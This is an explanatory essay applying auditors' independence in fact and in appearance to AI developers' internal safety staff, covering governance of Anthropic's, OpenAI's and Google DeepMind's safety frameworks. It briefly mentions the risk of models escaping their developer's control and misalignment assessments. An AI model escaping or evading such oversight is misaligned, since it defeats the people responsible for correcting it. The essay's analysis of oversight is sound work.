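# Independence in fact and independence in appearance for internal AI safety staff

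## What auditors mean by independence in fact and in appearance

Auditor independence is the requirement that the people who check a company's accounts reach their conclusions free of that company's influence. Auditors must be independent in fact, which depends on their own state of mind, and in appearance, which depends on what an informed outsider would conclude about them. Accountants have worked with this distinction for decades and have catalogued the pressures that threaten each kind of independence. The same question of independence now arises for a much newer occupation, the employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies who assess whether their employer's models are safe.

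A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A model acquires its abilities from very large quantities of text and other data, and its developer learns much of what it can do only by testing it afterwards. Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and responding to severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks include models that could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, and models that escape their developer's control. A framework typically links dangerous abilities to the precautions the company intends to have in place once a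 model shows those abilities.

The developer's own employees do much of the work that a framework calls for. Here, "safety staff" means the employees who test the models, write or review the risk assessments, or approve decisions based on them. One may spend weeks trying to get a new model to help plan an attack. Another writes up the results and judges how much risk remains, and a senior colleague then decides whether the company can release the model. Outsiders depend on that judgment and can seldom check it, roughly as investors depend on an auditor's opinion. But many safety staff hold shares in the company, and some helped build the model in question.

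### The two definitions

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the accounting profession's international code of ethics, usually called the IESBA Code. According to IESBA, more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to it, including 18 of the G20 economies. IESBA published the latest edition in October 2025. The 2024 edition, which ACCA, a large professional body, issued to its members as *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2025), formally defines both parts of independence.

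Independence in fact, which the Code calls independence of mind, is a state of mind in which a person reaches a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgment. It allows them to act with integrity, stay objective and exercise professional scepticism, which includes assessing the evidence critically. Independence in appearance is the absence of facts significant enough to lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that someone's judgment was compromised. These facts can concern the whole audit firm or a single member of the audit team.

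Independence of mind concerns the person, while independence in appearance concerns their circumstances, such as what they own, whom they used to work for, and who pays them. A person can have either one without the other.

### Why the profession demands both

An auditor's state of mind is very hard to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, rewrote its auditor independence rules in November 2000. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* says that direct proof of bias would take a confession or "some way of recording the auditor's thoughts". Outsiders must usually infer from the circumstances whether an auditor could have judged without bias.

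Investors who distrust an auditor gain little from the auditor's opinion, even when it is correct. The SEC therefore distinguished two goals, objective audits and public confidence that audits are objective, and noted that they overlap a great deal but are not identical.

The U.S. Supreme Court had drawn on the same idea in 1984, in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* The federal tax authority was investigating the oil company Amerada Hess and wanted the papers in which the company's auditor had analysed the weak points of its tax position. A lower court had protected those papers, much as the law protects a lawyer's working notes. The justices unanimously rejected the comparison, because a lawyer must present the client's case in the best possible light, whereas an auditor owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, stockholders and the investing public. The Court called the auditor a "public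 watchdog". In a passage that the SEC later quoted, it added that accounts must be accurate and that the public must also perceive them as accurate. If investors saw the auditor as the client's advocate, the audit might lose its value.

Opinion surveys from the period show how far the two goals can diverge. In June 2000 the consultancy Brand Finance asked investment analysts about audit firms that also sold consulting and other services to the companies they audited. Of the analysts with an opinion, 94% thought that large fees for these services were likely to compromise the audit. Yet an expert panel on audit effectiveness, also cited by the SEC, found that the extra services had made the audit more effective in about a quarter of the engagements that included them. The two findings are compatible because the analysts were reporting how much they trusted the auditors while the panel was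 looking at how well the audits worked, and neither finding measures the auditors' independence of mind.

Some accountants and companies urged the SEC to drop appearances and require only independence in fact, arguing that nobody can say precisely what a reasonable investor would think. The SEC replied that this would make matters worse. A rule about fact alone would turn every dispute into an inquiry into one person's state of mind, whereas anyone can check shareholdings, fees and job offers. This argument is hard to answer on enforcement grounds, but under a standard based on observable circumstances, some auditors whose judgment was sound will fail and others whose judgment was unsound will pass.

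### The reasonable and informed third party test

Under the test in ACCA's text of the Code, the accountant considers whether an informed, impartial observer would probably reach the same conclusions. The observer weighs everything relevant that the accountant knows, or could reasonably know, at the time. The observer need not be an accountant, but has enough knowledge and experience to understand the accountant's conclusions and evaluate them fairly.

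This makes appearance stricter than reputation in some ways and looser in others. An auditor who hides a shareholding fails the test even if the public never learns of it, because the imagined observer knows what the auditor knows, but one whom the newspapers suspect because of a false rumour passes. The observer also judges without hindsight. The SEC uses a similar test, in which the observer is a reasonable investor who knows all relevant facts and circumstances. In the final version of its rule, it changed the verb from "perceive" to "conclude", so that the investor must conclude that the auditor cannot judge impartially. The SEC said the change was not substantive and was meant to make clear that passing impressions were not the standard.

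A weakness of the test is that, under the Code, accountants apply it to themselves. Someone whose judgment is already biased may well imagine an observer who agrees with them. IESBA acknowledges that conscious or unconscious bias affects how accountants identify and evaluate threats, and it recommends expert advice, consultation with colleagues and training to reduce the effect of bias. In the United States, the SEC can also apply the general standard from outside, but it rarely does. Munter (2022), in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*, a statement by the SEC's accounting staff, counted four enforcement actions in a decade that rested mainly on that standard.

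### Identifying, evaluating and addressing threats

Under the Code's conceptual framework, accountants identify threats, evaluate them, and address those that are too serious to leave alone. A threat is a circumstance that could compromise judgment, whether or not it has done so, so saying that an auditor faces one is not an accusation.

IESBA sorts threats into five categories.

| Threat | Definition | An ordinary audit example |
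|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The risk that a financial or other personal stake influences judgment | An auditor owns shares in the company whose accounts she audits |
| Self-review | The risk that people fail to judge properly work that they or their colleagues did | A firm installs a client's accounting system and then reports on whether the system works |
| Advocacy | The risk that promoting an organisation's position compromises objectivity about it | An auditor argues a client's side in a dispute with a third party |
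| Familiarity | The risk that long or close ties make someone too sympathetic or too accepting | An auditor has worked on the same client's accounts for many years |
| Intimidation | The risk that real or perceived pressure, such as possible dismissal, deters objective judgment | A client threatens to replace the auditor in a quarrel over how to record a sale |

One circumstance can fall under several of these categories. A long-serving auditor whose income depends on a single client faces both a familiarity threat, which is the usual reason for rotating audit partners, and a self-interest threat. An intimidation threat can arise without any bullying. One example in ACCA's text is an accountant who feels pressured to agree with a client simply because the client knows more about the matter.

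The International Federation of Accountants' *Exploring the IESBA Code* describes an audit firm examining a manufacturer that plans to expand abroad. The auditor's software flags several large bank transfers. The firm's advisory group consulted on the expansion plan, which creates a self-review threat. The firm has also agreed to help defend the company in court if necessary, which creates an advocacy threat. And the chief executive threatens to fire the firm if it spends extra time on the foreign transactions. An investor would have reason to wonder whether the auditor will ignore the transfers, although these facts don't prove that it will.

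In the second step, the accountant asks whether each threat is at an acceptable level. A threat is at an acceptable level if an accountant applying the third party test would probably conclude that he or she was still complying with the profession's principles. Accountants must consider the combined effect of several threats and reassess them when the facts change. They may also consider surrounding conditions, such as a good complaints system or a regulator with disciplinary powers. IFAC judged that the threats in its example would most likely be too high.

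Under the Code, an accountant has three options when a threat is above that level. The first is to remove the circumstance that creates it, for instance by selling the shares. The second is to apply a safeguard, which is an action that reduces a threat to an acceptable level, such as having a qualified person from outside the team review the work or paying another firm to redo part of it. If neither works, the accountant must decline the job or give it up. A general policy in favour of ethical conduct is not a safeguard, because a safeguard is a specific action against a specific threat. For some threats no safeguard is enough. IFAC points out, for example, that the standards forbid auditors outright from holding a financial interest in a company they audit.

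### The four principles in the American rule

The SEC's rule on auditor independence, Rule 2-01, is organised differently. Its introduction, in SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, contains four principles that the commissioners consider first when they look at a relationship or service. They ask whether it

- creates a mutual or conflicting interest between the auditor and the client,
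- places the auditor in the position of auditing his or her own work,
- results in the auditor acting as management or an employee of the client, or
- places the auditor in the position of being an advocate for the client.

Three of these correspond to threats in the Code: self-interest, self-review and advocacy. The first principle covers mutual interests as well as conflicting ones, so an auditor who prospers when the client prospers has a problem even though their interests don't conflict. The principle about acting as management or an employee has no single counterpart among the five threats. Familiarity and intimidation are missing from the American list, but they can still matter under the rule's general standard, which requires the SEC to consider all relevant circumstances.

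The larger difference is that an accountant following the Code can often keep an awkward engagement by bringing in a reviewer, but under the American rule a reviewer is not enough once a reasonable investor would conclude that the auditor cannot be impartial. Munter stressed that safeguards cannot mitigate or cure a violation, even where other regulators might accept them. Rule 2-01 also lists relationships and services that end an auditor's independence automatically, including any direct investment in the client and, in most cases, keeping the client's books. Auditors must avoid everything on the list, but Munter warned audit firms against treating it as a checklist, because the general standard applies to everything the list leaves out.

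### Four combinations

Either kind of independence can exist without the other, so there are four possible cases. For example, four different auditors might examine a supermarket chain whose managers have overvalued their unsold stock.

The first auditor has no connection to the chain. She finds the overvaluation, insists on a correction and gets it. She is independent, and an informed observer would conclude that she is.

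The second auditor inherited shares in the chain from an aunt and kept them. She insists on the correction just as firmly, though it will cost her money. Her judgment is sound, but an observer who knew about the shares would doubt it. The SEC makes an exception for unsolicited gifts and inheritances if the auditor disposes of the shares as soon as practicable, and within 30 days of knowing about them and having the right to sell. After that, she is not independent under the SEC's rules, however well she behaves.

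The third auditor has no financial stake in the chain, no friends there and no hope of favours from it. But he has come to believe wholeheartedly in the founder's vision of how people will shop, so he interprets each doubtful figure in the company's favour and accepts the valuation. An observer would see no outward sign of this bias, so the auditor appears independent although he is not.

The fourth auditor also keeps the chain's books. He valued the stock himself, sees nothing wrong with the valuation and approves it, so he is independent neither in fact nor in appearance.

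Rules about shares, fees and employment disqualify the second and fourth auditors and allow the first and third, regardless of whether their judgment is actually independent. Disqualifying the second auditor excludes a good judge, which is arguably justified for the sake of public trust. The third auditor is more troubling, because investors rely on his opinion with full confidence and nothing in his circumstances would warn them against it.

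### Honesty, competence and authority

The third auditor is not lying. In the Code, honesty is part of integrity, the duty to be straightforward and to stand one's ground under pressure, while freedom from bias is part of objectivity. Independence supports both, but an honest person can report a biased conclusion and believe it. Questioning someone's independence is therefore different from calling them dishonest, although they may not hear it that way.

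Competence is separate from independence. An outsider with no ties to a bank and no understanding of its loans is independent but can't audit it usefully. The two can conflict, because the people who know an organisation best have usually worked closely with it. Audit firms argued to the SEC in 2000 that consulting for a client taught them about its business and so improved their audits. The SEC replied by quoting a former chief accountant, who had observed that this argument, taken to its extreme, would have auditors keeping the books themselves. It added that about three-quarters of the public companies audited by the five largest firms bought no consulting services from their auditor, and that it saw no sign that their audits were worse. Too little competence can also weaken independence, as when an accountant defers to a client because the client knows more.

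Authority is the power to give a conclusion practical effect. The ACCA text lists it separately when it describes a suitable reviewer, who must have the knowledge, skills, experience and authority to review the work objectively. Auditors of public companies have a good deal of it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in the *Arthur Young* case that if managers hold back information, the auditor cannot give the accounts a clean opinion and must issue a qualified or adverse one, or decline to give an opinion. Any of these alerts investors, and the Court thought that responsible managers would not run that risk. A safety researcher at an AI developer may judge a model just as independently and conclude that it is too dangerous to release, but what happens next depends on the powers the company has given her.

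## Whether an employee can be independent of an employer

The comparison with auditing seems to fail immediately, because safety staff work for the company whose models they assess. Under the American rule, an external auditor who acted as the client's employee would not be independent, and no safeguard would change that. The developer pays its safety staff, and its managers instruct them and can dismiss them. A critic could say that safety staff have no independence that a threat could damage.

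Safety staff cannot replace an outside auditor, and a developer that presented their conclusions as an independent audit would mislead the public. But the accounting profession also expects unbiased judgment from employees. The IESBA Code requires accountants in a company's own finance department to be objective, though it does not require them to be independent of the company. Internal auditors are a closer comparison, since many are employees whose whole job is to examine their employer.

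### Independence for the function, objectivity for the person

Internal auditors examine how an organisation governs itself and manages its risks, and report their findings to its board. Their current rules, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect in January 2025. The institute's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) shows them beside the 2017 rules they replaced.

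The Institute asks the audit function, meaning the team and its place in the organisation, to be independent, and each auditor to be objective. It defines independence as freedom from conditions that impair the function's ability to carry out its responsibilities without bias. Objectivity is an unbiased mental attitude, which is close to what the IESBA Code calls independence of mind. Both the function's independence and an auditor's objectivity can be impaired in fact or only in appearance, and auditors must disclose either kind of impairment.

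An internal audit team's independence depends mainly on the board. The head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work the team examines. The board approves the team's charter, plan and budget, makes the final decision on hiring and removing its head, and meets the head without senior management present. At least once a year, the head must confirm the team's independence to the board and report any incident that may have compromised it.

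The Institute's examples of impairment include managers pressing auditors to change a finding, withholding records, and cutting the budget until the team cannot do its job. In another example, a head of audit who reports to the chief financial officer has to audit the treasury, which the same officer runs. Even a well-placed audit function keeps some ties to management. The 2017 rules gave board approval of the audit chief's pay as an example of proper reporting, but under the 2024 rules the board gives senior management its input on pay.

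The most relevant rule for individuals is that internal auditors must refrain from assessing specific activities for which they were previously responsible. The Institute presumes that objectivity is impaired if they had that responsibility within the previous 12 months. Suppose a researcher spends the spring building a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, then moves to internal audit in June. She could not assess that filter until the following June at the earliest, but she could immediately assess the company's defences against theft, provided she had not worked on them.

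An employee can meet these standards because they require independence from the managers and activities under examination, not from the employer. This only partly answers the objection. Internal auditors write chiefly for a board, which can question them and look at their evidence, while safety staff also produce conclusions for the public, which can do neither. Internal auditors' independence also depends on particular arrangements, so safety staff do not become independent merely by having a similar job.

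### Building, overseeing and giving assurance

Banks and other large organisations commonly divide work on risk among three roles, known as the three lines. People in the first line build or run things and are responsible for the resulting risks. People in the second line oversee risk by setting limits, advising the first line and challenging its decisions. The third line, which includes internal audit, gives the board assurance, an evidence-based opinion on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

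At an AI developer, the builders include the engineers who train a model and those who make its safeguards. The overseers decide which abilities count as dangerous, test for them and write up the risk. Someone giving assurance would check whether the tests were sound and whether the company had kept to its own framework, and would report the findings to the board.

Safety staff can hold more than one of these roles. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is building. When she measures how well the refusals hold up, she is overseeing, and if she then reviews the chapter on refusals in the company's risk report, she is providing something like assurance on her own work. The overlap makes sense because the person who made a protection often knows best how it fails. But the three roles are useful because different people hold them, and that benefit is lost when one person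 holds all three.

The overlap extends to the top of the organisation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, which is a first-line power. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy and whether it has enough resources, which is second-line work. Employees can report suspected breaches to the officer, who investigates them, much as someone in the third line might. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. Anthropic has limited some of the conflicts by letting employees report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by requiring that any report about the officer reach at least one board member.

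Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell from an earlier version of the policy whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second, and version 3.4 still leaves this unclear.

### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, the precautions it has taken, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out the ordinary procedure.

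1. Subject matter experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees comment on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The company usually also consults outside experts it trusts.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with these comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
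4. Once they have approved the report, they send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it, but both must approve the report if marginal risk analysis is a major part of the case for going ahead.

A Risk Report produced this way resembles a company's accounts more than an auditor's opinion on them, because employees prepare it and management signs it off. That is not a fault in itself, but it makes the drafters' role closer to that of a finance department than of internal audit. The best internal check is probably the second step, because the board and the Trust see the critics' comments as well as the finished report. At least 200 employees also receive the full text, so many people could notice a serious omission. The policy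 does not require any of the drafters or commenters to be free of responsibility for the models and protections they discuss.

Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance, and about once a year it commissions an outside firm to do the same, but the outside review checks procedure, not whether the conclusions were right. An early internal review did find lapses, and Anthropic published the results in October 2024 and keeps them in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which can make a model look less capable than it is. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but it also concluded that every lapse posed minimal risk, and outsiders had to take its word for that.

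Outside review of a Risk Report's substance is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic judges that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their views may arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

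It is unclear whether the first condition now holds. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But the duty to seek outside review depends on what the company concludes about a particular model, so people inside the company determine when that review is required.

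The policy is much stricter about outside reviewers than about the employees they check. Outside reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. The policy has no equivalent rule for the people who draft and approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find errors, but its review is not third-party assurance, because Claude models are the subject of the assessment.

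### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. In the 2025 version of its framework, which Stelling and colleagues examined, staff compile test results into one report and describe the planned protections in another. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the remaining risk and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can demand information and review their decision, and the board can reverse it. An adviser who only recommends has less reason to defend the outcome than one who also approves it, but is easier to leave out.

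Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is far less specific. It mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, so a reader cannot tell who advises, who decides, or whether they are the same people.

### What twelve companies put in writing

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, wanted to know how such frameworks compare with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. In December 2025 they assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, giving lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for firm promises. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

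Three of the governance criteria relate directly to the separation of roles. They cover an executive specifically responsible for risk, a board committee that oversees risk, and internal audit. The table gives the results for five of the companies, including G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates.

| Company | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | All governance criteria |
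|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 20% |

Different companies have different strengths. Anthropic has the officer, OpenAI has the board committee, and Microsoft scored highest on internal audit just for stating that its framework falls under the company's general audit procedures. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied the best governance commitment on each criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in any area of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices that already exist elsewhere, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may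 still have to be invented.

These scores rate only what each company's framework says. A company gets no credit for a capable audit team that its framework does not mention, and OpenAI's 90% does not mean that its board has ever reversed a decision. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten, although version 3.4 does not establish an internal audit function either. The assessors also faced a self-review threat, which they disclose, because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework and G42 came second on governance. They published reasons for every score, so a sceptical reader can check for favouritism.

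### A proposal for internal audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how a developer might fill the third role. They did so partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires companies to make someone responsible for providing assurance about how they manage severe risks. The results must be reported to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify who should do this work.

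Auditors could examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour. This examines the source of the danger directly, but it is expensive and can delay releases, and the findings quickly go out of date. Auditors could instead examine the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, or how the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched for attackers to exploit.

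The choice of auditors affects independence most directly. An in-house team knows the company and can handle its secrets safely, but outsiders may feel that the company is judging its own work. The obvious recruits are safety staff, who might end up auditing controls they had recently helped to design. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, by the figure that Gomez and colleagues cite. Under the Institute's 12-month presumption, a recruit who had worked on each one would therefore have to avoid auditing about three generations of her own work.

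An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner. But it would know less about how the company operates, and the company would have to share its most sensitive information with it. If the firm also sold consulting to the developer, it would have the same conflict of interest that worried the SEC in 2000. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive material could then stay with the internal auditors. This arrangement takes more coordination, and the specialists sometimes have to rely on what the company tells them.

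High-risk areas in other industries are typically audited once a year, but an AI developer may release several models in that time. Quarterly audits would keep up better but would repeatedly take the same safety staff away from their work. The proposal therefore combines annual audits of stable arrangements with more frequent audits where risks change fastest. It also includes rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after unexpected events, and automated checks on some systems.

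Auditors also need evidence, and internal auditors normally expect unrestricted access to it. They can use policies and organisation charts to confirm only that a control exists on paper. They need interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow it, and technical data to judge a model. That data could do great harm in the wrong hands. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and time-limited access. If a company still refuses access, they recommend that the auditors state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

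The proposal is a careful design argued from professional standards and other industries, but it does not report on anything an AI developer has tried. An audit team would also not remove the overlap between building and overseeing. It would, however, give the company some staff who have no model to ship or risk report to defend, and who answer to the board. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at publicly listed companies, and Anthropic has just become one. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates its share offering to 19 November 2026. Internal auditors at a listed company ordinarily examine its financial controls, and they would examine Anthropic's Risk Reports only if the board put those in the audit plan.

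## How honest people come to biased judgments

A reporting line to the board can protect internal auditors from managers who want a finding changed. It does much less for an auditor who sincerely agrees with those managers, like the one in the supermarket example who approved an inflated valuation because he believed in the founder's vision. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study decision-making, think honest mistakes like this damage auditing more than fraud does.

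"Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits" appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2002. Congress had just passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which responded to the Enron and WorldCom scandals with a new audit regulator and tougher penalties for fraud. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting, the article argued that honest and meticulous auditors can distort an audit without meaning to, and that penalties do not solve that problem. Bazerman and Loewenstein had been making the argument since "The Impossibility of Auditor Independence", published in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 1997.

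Honest people can reach biased judgments through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in favour of a preferred conclusion, usually without noticing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) described how this might happen over a career and called the result moral seduction. They thought deliberate corruption was "probably the exception". In their theory, pressures to slant conclusions build up gradually, and most professionals under them never realise how far their judgment has moved.

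That last claim would be very hard to confirm from audit records. At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove intentional bias, and the accounting firms replied that nobody had produced one. Moore and colleagues compared this to demanding proof that smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer, and added that an auditor with an unconscious bias would have no corrupt intent to write down. This is a fair reply, but it also means the lack of a memo cannot show whether those audits were unconsciously biased or sound. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from laboratory experiments.

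### From ambiguous evidence to sincere belief

Honest people's biased judgments start with evidence that allows more than one answer. For example, an auditor may have to decide whether a manufacturer can still count money owed by its largest customer as an asset when the payment is six months late. Such questions are common in accounting. Martin mentions a survey in which 67% of audit partners said they negotiated with at least half of their clients over how to account for various items.

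The auditor also has a reason to prefer one answer, because the manufacturer wants to keep the asset on its books and companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. That preference can bias her judgment even if she never thinks about losing the client.

The auditor's preference then affects how closely she examines each piece of evidence. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) borrows a description from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. When people want to believe something they ask "Can I believe it?", and when they don't they ask "Must I believe it?" The auditor accepts a friendly letter from the late payer. When she hears that the same customer has laid off staff, she asks for confirmation, thinks of other explanations and decides that the news proves little. Each step is reasonable, and a colleague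 who reviewed her file might find nothing wrong with it, but her judgment is biased because she held the news of the layoffs to a stricter standard than the letter.

The client also usually proposes a figure, which the auditor then accepts or rejects. Moore and colleagues cite research in which people endorsed someone else's biased proposal more readily than they made one of their own. By the end, our auditor can recall many reasons for the client's figure and few against it, and she believes the opinion she signs.

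Her sense of professional duty may not correct all this. Moore and Loewenstein think it often fails because self-interest works automatically, quickly and outside awareness, whereas thinking about one's obligations takes deliberate effort. Deliberate thought can overrule the automatic response, but less reliably when the mind is busy. In one experiment they describe, people memorising a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad much more often than people memorising a two-digit number. Choosing a dessert is very different from judging evidence, and Moore and Loewenstein claim only that many conflicts of interest work like this.

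### How small concessions accumulate

The moral seduction theory adds that unconscious bias can turn into conscious fraud over several years. In the first year, an auditor lets a client keep a practice at the edge of what the rules permit. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would mean questioning last year's decision. In the third, she approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are working together to hide what happened in earlier years, though she never decided to become corrupt. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, but they do not document the individual steps.

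Timing makes such concessions easier. An auditor who issues a critical report loses income and goodwill immediately, but the penalty for an unjustified clean report is uncertain and may be years away. People tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one.

Having to justify a decision to others can improve or worsen people's judgment, depending on the audience. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards it before deciding and to defend their decision afterwards. They think more self-critically when they respect the audience's expertise and cannot guess its views. Andersen had such an audience in its Professional Standards Group, whose job was to hold the firm's auditors to high standards. Members of the group objected to parts of the Enron audit, but the firm's most senior people overruled them.

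### A motorcycle accident

In the best-known experiments on self-serving judgment, one participant plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another plays the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Each then predicts what a judge awarded after reading the same material, with a reward for accuracy, and the two try to settle out of court. The judge had awarded $30,560. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a series of these experiments in which the plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice the defendants'.

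People who happen to be optimistic about a case might also be stubborn negotiators, so the gap alone does not show that having a side causes the trouble. To address this, a 1995 version of the experiment, described in Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), had some pairs learn their roles before reading the testimony and others only after reading it and making their predictions. If people read selectively, the first group should disagree more and settle less often, because distorting evidence while reading it is easier than changing an unbiased estimate later. The first group did settle less often.

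*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements again fell when people knew their roles first, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the original and new results together shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful. They attributed the Bayesian result to the smaller effect and found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. A more cautious reading is that the direction of the effect held up, but its original size should not be relied on. The replication also does not show how much of the effect would remain outside a laboratory.

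In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues tested whether the bias came from neglecting evidence. They divided 98 business students into 49 pairs and asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. The students evidently could see the weaknesses in their case but had given them little weight until asked. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. Those people expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune.

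Being assigned a side can bias people's judgment within minutes. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) assigned 391 law students to argue for the government or the defendant, or to act as judge, in a mock Supreme Court hearing on insider trading. The students then predicted the outcome of the real case. Over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The share among judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. A reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

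Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for this result. Other research had found that the bias persists after the role ends and people no longer have a motive to favour their side. An alternative explanation is that people build a coherent story from the evidence and then discount whatever doesn't fit. If that is right, removing a person's financial stake may not cure the bias, because they may keep the story they have already built.

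### Auditors, buyers and sellers

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five short cases with no clear answer under the accounting rules. In one case, a sports retailer sells lifetime memberships for $70 and counts the whole sum as this year's income. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were advising an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The difference was statistically significant, though not large.

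The rest of this experiment supports the theory less well. The first group's own estimates of the right figures were also more favorable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant. Whether the auditors worked out their own figure before or after seeing the client's made no detectable difference, although the theory suggests that approving someone else's figure should invite more bias. The auditors also rejected the company's accounting nearly three-quarters of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen aggressive accounting, and they had reason to expect suspicion because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all the participants had recently left Arthur Andersen. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* describes the same 139 auditors as part of the 2002 article's evidence, so this experiment is not a later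 confirmation of that article.

Two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public, were designed to find the cause. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company called E-Settle, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. The agents first advised their clients, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the figure from a panel of eight finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. Agents who had knowingly slanted their advice to help their clients therefore had good reason to give their real estimate in the private valuation.

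In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, others earned more if their client got a good price, and a third group could hope for future business. These differences did not significantly change the private valuations, but only 56 people acted as agents, or about nine for each combination of side and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The firmer result is that agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by doing so.

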